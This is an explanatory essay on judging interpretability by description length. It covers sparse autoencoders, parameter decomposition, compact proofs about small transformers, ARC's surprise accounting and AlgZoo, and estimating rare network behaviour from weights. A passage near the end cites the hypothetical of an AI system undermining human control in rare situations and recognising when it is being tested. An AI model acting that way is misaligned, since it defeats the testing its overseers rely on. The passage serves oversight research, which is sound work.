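Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied description length to sparse autoencoders. They imagine sending a model's activations to a friend in two parts. One is the SAE's list of directions, which the friend needs only once. The other is a message for each token that gives the active features and their strengths. If L₀ features are active out of D, and each strength takes B bits, the message takes at most about

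L₀ × (B + log₂ D) bits.

Suppose a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on GPT-2 has 25,000 features, of which 65 are active on each token. Each active feature takes about 14.6 bits to identify and 7 bits to record its strength, so describing the active features takes 65 × 21.6 ≈ 1,405 bits per token. Sending the layer's 768 activations directly, also at 7 bits each, takes 5,376 bits.

At the opposite extreme, every possible 128-token text could have its own feature, so that each text activates only one. Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate that describing a text this way would take 13,993 bits, but their formula gives only about 2,006. They seem to have multiplied by the 7 bits of precision instead of adding them. Both figures are higher than the SAE's, so the sparsest description isn't the shortest.

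Ayonrinde and colleagues note that the comparison slightly favours the SAE, whose reconstruction explains only 93% of the variance. Suppose the missing 7% is spread evenly over the 768 numbers, like noise. The errors would then be about √0.07, or 26%, as large as the activations, so at the same precision each would take just under 2 bits less to send than an activation. Sending corrections for them would take about 3,900 bits and bring the total to about 5,300, almost as much as the activations themselves. Ayonrinde and colleagues instead accept any description whose error is below a chosen tolerance, without corrections. That is reasonable if the missing part is noise, but Leask and colleagues found that GPT-2 predicts text less well from SAE reconstructions than from its real activations.

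The description length also includes the list of directions, which contains 25,000 × 768, or 19.2 million, numbers. Spread over a billion tokens, these add very little per token. But a GPT-2 layer of this width has only about 7 million weights, so an SAE can shorten the description of the activations without shortening the description of the model.

Description length is more helpful for choosing between SAEs. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs of different widths on images of handwritten digits and compared those with equal reconstruction error. The narrowest learned small fragments of digits, and the widest learned features that looked like whole digits from the dataset. The SAE with the shortest description learned pen strokes that could appear in several digits.

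The measure can also show when a combined feature is worth having. Suppose two properties are each present 10% of the time. An SAE can use one feature for each property, or three features, for the first alone, the second alone, and both together. Using three always reduces the average number of active features. But if the properties are independent, it increases the average number of bits needed to specify which are present from 0.94 to 0.95. If the properties occur together 9% of the time, using three features reduces that number to 0.60. Minimising description length would therefore prevent some of the unhelpful splitting that a sparsity penalty encourages.

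Ayonrinde and colleagues also require that a reader be able to understand each feature separately, a condition that description length doesn't cover. If the reader had to consider features in pairs, 25,000 features would give over 312 million pairs.

### Taking the weights apart

Parameter decomposition describes the weights themselves. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), Braun and colleagues point out that a neuron-by-neuron description of a network is perfectly accurate but doesn't reflect its underlying mechanisms. Their method treats all the weights as one long list of numbers and writes it as a sum of other lists of the same length, called components:

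weights = component 1 + component 2 + component 3 + …

The method is based on the principle that the shortest description is the best, so it looks for simple components, only a few of which are needed on any one input.

Suppose a network with a million weights can be split into 1,000 components that each take 1,000 numbers to specify. If the network uses only ten components on an input, 10,000 numbers describe its computation on that input. But describing all the components still takes a million numbers, as many as the weights. Decomposition can therefore make the explanation for each input much shorter without shortening the complete account, unless the components also have patterns in common.

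Testing such a method requires networks whose mechanisms are known. Braun and colleagues introduced a 50-neuron model that seemed to compute 100 functions. Bhagat and colleagues later found that its neurons' input and output directions lie mostly in a 50-dimensional subspace set by the accidental mixing of inputs. The 100 functions are therefore probably not the model's real mechanisms, and finding 100 matching components would not show that a method works.

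*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) presents a successor called adversarial parameter decomposition. For each input, the method uses ablation to look for the part of the weights that is necessary and sufficient to produce the output. In an adversarial test, an opponent chooses what to remove, so the test is harder to pass than one that removes everything at once. The commenter under Drori's post proposed the same kind of test for pruned circuits. The components must again add up to the network's weights, so they leave nothing out, whereas an SAE leaves out its reconstruction error. But a component can still be as hard to interpret as a neuron.

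### Proofs that use an explanation

A mathematical proof about a model has to cover even the parts its author doesn't understand. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses this requirement to test explanations of very small transformers. Each model received four numbers from 0 to 63 and had to output the largest. The researchers trained 151 models from different random starts, and the models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

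The mechanism is a single attention head that gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number that is one smaller, and copies what it attends to. If the two largest numbers are 60 and 50, the 60 gets over 200,000 times as much attention as the 50.

The researchers then proved statements of the form "this model is right on at least 95% of inputs". They measured a proof's length by the computation needed to check it. The longest proof runs the model on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs. A shorter one uses the model's structure to show that if the model is right on certain simpler inputs, it is right on the rest. To cover (5, 20, 60, 31), for example, one can check inputs such as (5, 5, 60, 31) and (20, 20, 60, 31). The shortest proofs also rely on the explanation of the attention head.

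| Proof | Operations to check it, approximately | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Try simpler inputs | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of the mechanism | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder handling of errors | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. Making it another 16 times shorter loses 25 points. Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs generally left fewer aspects of the model's behaviour unexplained. Gross and colleagues also found that, among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee was better when the simplified explanation fitted the model more closely. This is good evidence that short proofs depend on faithful explanations, although the work covered only one toy task and produced no new insights into the models.

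The main difficulty was what Gross and colleagues call structureless error. Every approximation leaves small errors, and a proof must allow for the worst way they could combine. In the earlier example of a neuron with 1,000 influences of +0.01 or −0.01, the total is typically about 0.3 in size, but the worst case is 10. Gross and colleagues could approximate the matrix that controls attention very accurately as a whole. But when they approximated each of the matrices multiplied to produce it, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee became worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel.

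Larger models have many more places for errors to combine, and trying every input is impossible. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens.

### Explanations for machines

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that supported the work on compact proofs, doubts that proofs will ever work for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that proofs are too strict because it is very hard to prove that something lacks structure. For instance, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but a tenth is the obvious estimate if one treats the digits as random. ARC proposes making estimates about neural networks in the same way, by assuming that the parts are unrelated except where someone has pointed out a connection, and revising the estimate when someone finds another.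 ARC calls this a heuristic explanation. For the transformers that find the largest of four numbers, this method gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees were.

Such an explanation has to let a computer estimate how the model will behave. It doesn't have to be readable, so it could have billions of terms. This avoids Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection about short-term memory, but the estimates still have to be right about rare cases.

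To judge these explanations, ARC uses surprise accounting, which resembles description length:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

Both parts are measured in bits. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p), so heads on a fair coin has a surprise of 1 bit. ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The two halves of the circuit receive the same inputs, and a final OR gate combines their outputs. The task is to explain why the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs.

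| What someone has noticed | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so noticing it removes more than half of the surprise. The last two patterns together mean that the two halves of the circuit always output opposite values. For any input, one half therefore outputs TRUE, which completes the explanation.

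"It always outputs TRUE" would be a much shorter description of the circuit's behaviour, but the 23-bit description explains why this particular circuit behaves that way. The number of bits depends on a choice of baseline, because counting 1 bit for the OR gate assumes that the gate was equally likely to be an AND.

In the third row, finding the pattern of NOT gates reduced the total by less than a tenth of a bit, but the explanation that reduced it to 23 bits depended on that finding. A similar local finding about a language model might look worthless until someone made the discovery that completed it. A low total can therefore show that an explanation is good, but researchers may be making progress even when the total doesn't fall.

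Under surprise accounting, ARC also counts a lookup table as a good enough explanation of memorised facts if no other explanation has a lower total surprise. A full understanding of a language model could therefore include a very long list of facts.

### Small models that nobody fully understands

In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* presented a set of models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters as a test for the ambitious programme. ARC considers a model fully understood when the total surprise of its explanation is no more than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the model. That number can't exceed the size of the weights. By this standard, the largest model ARC more or less understood had 32 parameters.

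The models it studied most closely read a sequence of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second largest.

| Parameters | Numbers in the sequence | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of a version built by hand | How far ARC understood the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | 100% | Fully |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | More or less fully |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | 99% | Partly |

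For the 10-parameter model, the researchers divided the possible inputs into regions where the output follows a simple formula. Their explanation took 14 bits for the signs and sizes of weights, 4 bits for comparisons between numbers in the formulas, and 22 bits for two pairs of numbers that were almost equal. The total of 40 bits is an eighth of the space the weights take up at 32 bits each. From these facts they calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

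The number of regions can grow exponentially with the length of the sequence, so checking every region is impractical for larger models. In the 432-parameter model, the researchers looked for features instead. One of its 16 neurons approximately stores the largest number seen before the latest one, and a second stores how far the latest number exceeds it. After 0.3 and 0.9, the first holds 0.3 and the second 0.6. Three more neurons store similar quantities, including the largest number when one position is left out. In the sequence 0.3, 0.9, 0.7, leaving out the 0.9 lowers the maximum to 0.7, while leaving out either of the others has no effect. Such features show where the largest number is and how large the second largest is.

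The explanation stopped there. Most of the other 11 neurons have denser connections, and the approximation errors mattered more as the features became more complex. ARC could not turn what it knew into an estimate of the model's accuracy as good as one from running the model on random inputs with the same amount of computing. It would consider such an estimate a major breakthrough and offered the problem as an open challenge.

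Keane, one of the readers who worked on the model, reported on LessWrong that the set of neurons switched off after a large input is quite stable. While the set of active neurons stays fixed, the model's steps are linear and can be combined into one. He described a hidden state that moves along a spiral, where its position indicates where the second-largest number was in the sequence. This is progress in explaining how the model tracks positions. He wrote that he was "getting close" to estimating the model's accuracy from its weights, which is a harder test than describing its activations.

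The hand-built versions are relevant to Hendrycks and Hiscott's claim that a model with a short explanation could have been simpler. For the two smallest models, understanding led to better models of the same kind. For the third, the hand-built version uses 22 neurons, which in the same layout means 726 parameters, compared with 432 in the trained model. The trained model is smaller but harder to explain, even though a clear algorithm exists for the task.

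ARC argues that since language models can easily do AlgZoo's tasks, fully understanding its models is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding language models. A defender of the ambitious programme could reply that tiny models have to share neurons, while a larger one might have room for something like the hand-built version. Gao and colleagues' larger sparse models did have smaller circuits. But AlgZoo shows that size isn't the only obstacle, because all 432 numbers fit on one page.

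### Estimating behaviour without running the model

ARC is mainly interested in behaviour that testing is likely to miss. In its June 2026 contest announcement, ARC gives the example of whether an AI system would undermine human control in some unusual situation. A highly intelligent system might recognise that it was being tested. Even if it didn't, behaviour that occurred on one input in a billion would be hard to detect, because a million random tests would have only a 0.1% chance of finding it.

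An estimate calculated from the weights can account for rare cases without sampling them. If a neuron's input follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output after ReLU is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Random sampling would need about 340,000 inputs to estimate this average with a typical error of 0.001.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extended such calculations to whole networks. The method tracks the activations' averages, how the activations vary together, and how far their distribution departs from a bell curve, updating these numbers layer by layer. In networks 256 neurons wide with four hidden layers, it beat sampling over a very wide range of computing budgets, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was larger for rarer events.

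These networks were untrained and had random weights, so the assumption that their parts are unrelated was true by design. A trained network might have a mechanism that acts only on rare inputs, and an estimate that treated its parts as unrelated could miss it completely. ARC says that even tiny trained networks are difficult to estimate well. It hopes to start with an estimate for a random network and update it at each step of training.

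Depth is a problem even for random networks. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error depends on the number of hidden layers divided by the width, which was 4/256, or 1/64, in their main experiment. In the first phase of ARC's contest, the networks were 256 wide and 32 layers deep, a ratio of 1/8. A participant, jamesrahenry, reported in August that sampling was still the best approach. That report may be incomplete, because *A technique census of Phase 1* warns that most of the better-scoring entries are undocumented. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the second phase uses networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep, which returns the ratio to 1/64. Submissions close on 17 October 2026. If methods that read the weights can't beat sampling in this phase, ARC's programme will have a serious problem before it reaches trained networks.

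### What each side should predict

Researchers could compare these views by explaining a series of increasingly large models trained in the same way. For each model, they would separately count the bits needed for general rules, stored facts, and errors that nobody can explain. Facts need their own count because larger models usually store more of them, and a longer list of facts doesn't mean that a model's algorithms are harder to understand.

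People who favour the ambitious programme should predict that the rules and the unexplained errors together grow much more slowly than the weights, and that each explanation makes the next one easier. They should also expect someone to explain the 432-parameter model soon, and the same methods to work on models with thousands of parameters without years of new effort.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's view implies that the unexplained part should grow about as fast as the model. A short account's errors should be concentrated in unusual inputs, and adding more circuits should do little to reduce them. If Nanda is right that models have a legible structure with a long, messy tail, the rules should stay fairly short while the tail keeps growing. A short account would then remain useful for common behaviour, and the benefit of extending it would level off.

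ARC's approach leads to a different prediction, that explanations could become too long for anyone to read and still give better estimates than sampling for the same amount of computing, especially for rare events. Researchers could test this by planting rare behaviours with known frequencies in trained networks and checking whether estimates made from the weights detect them.
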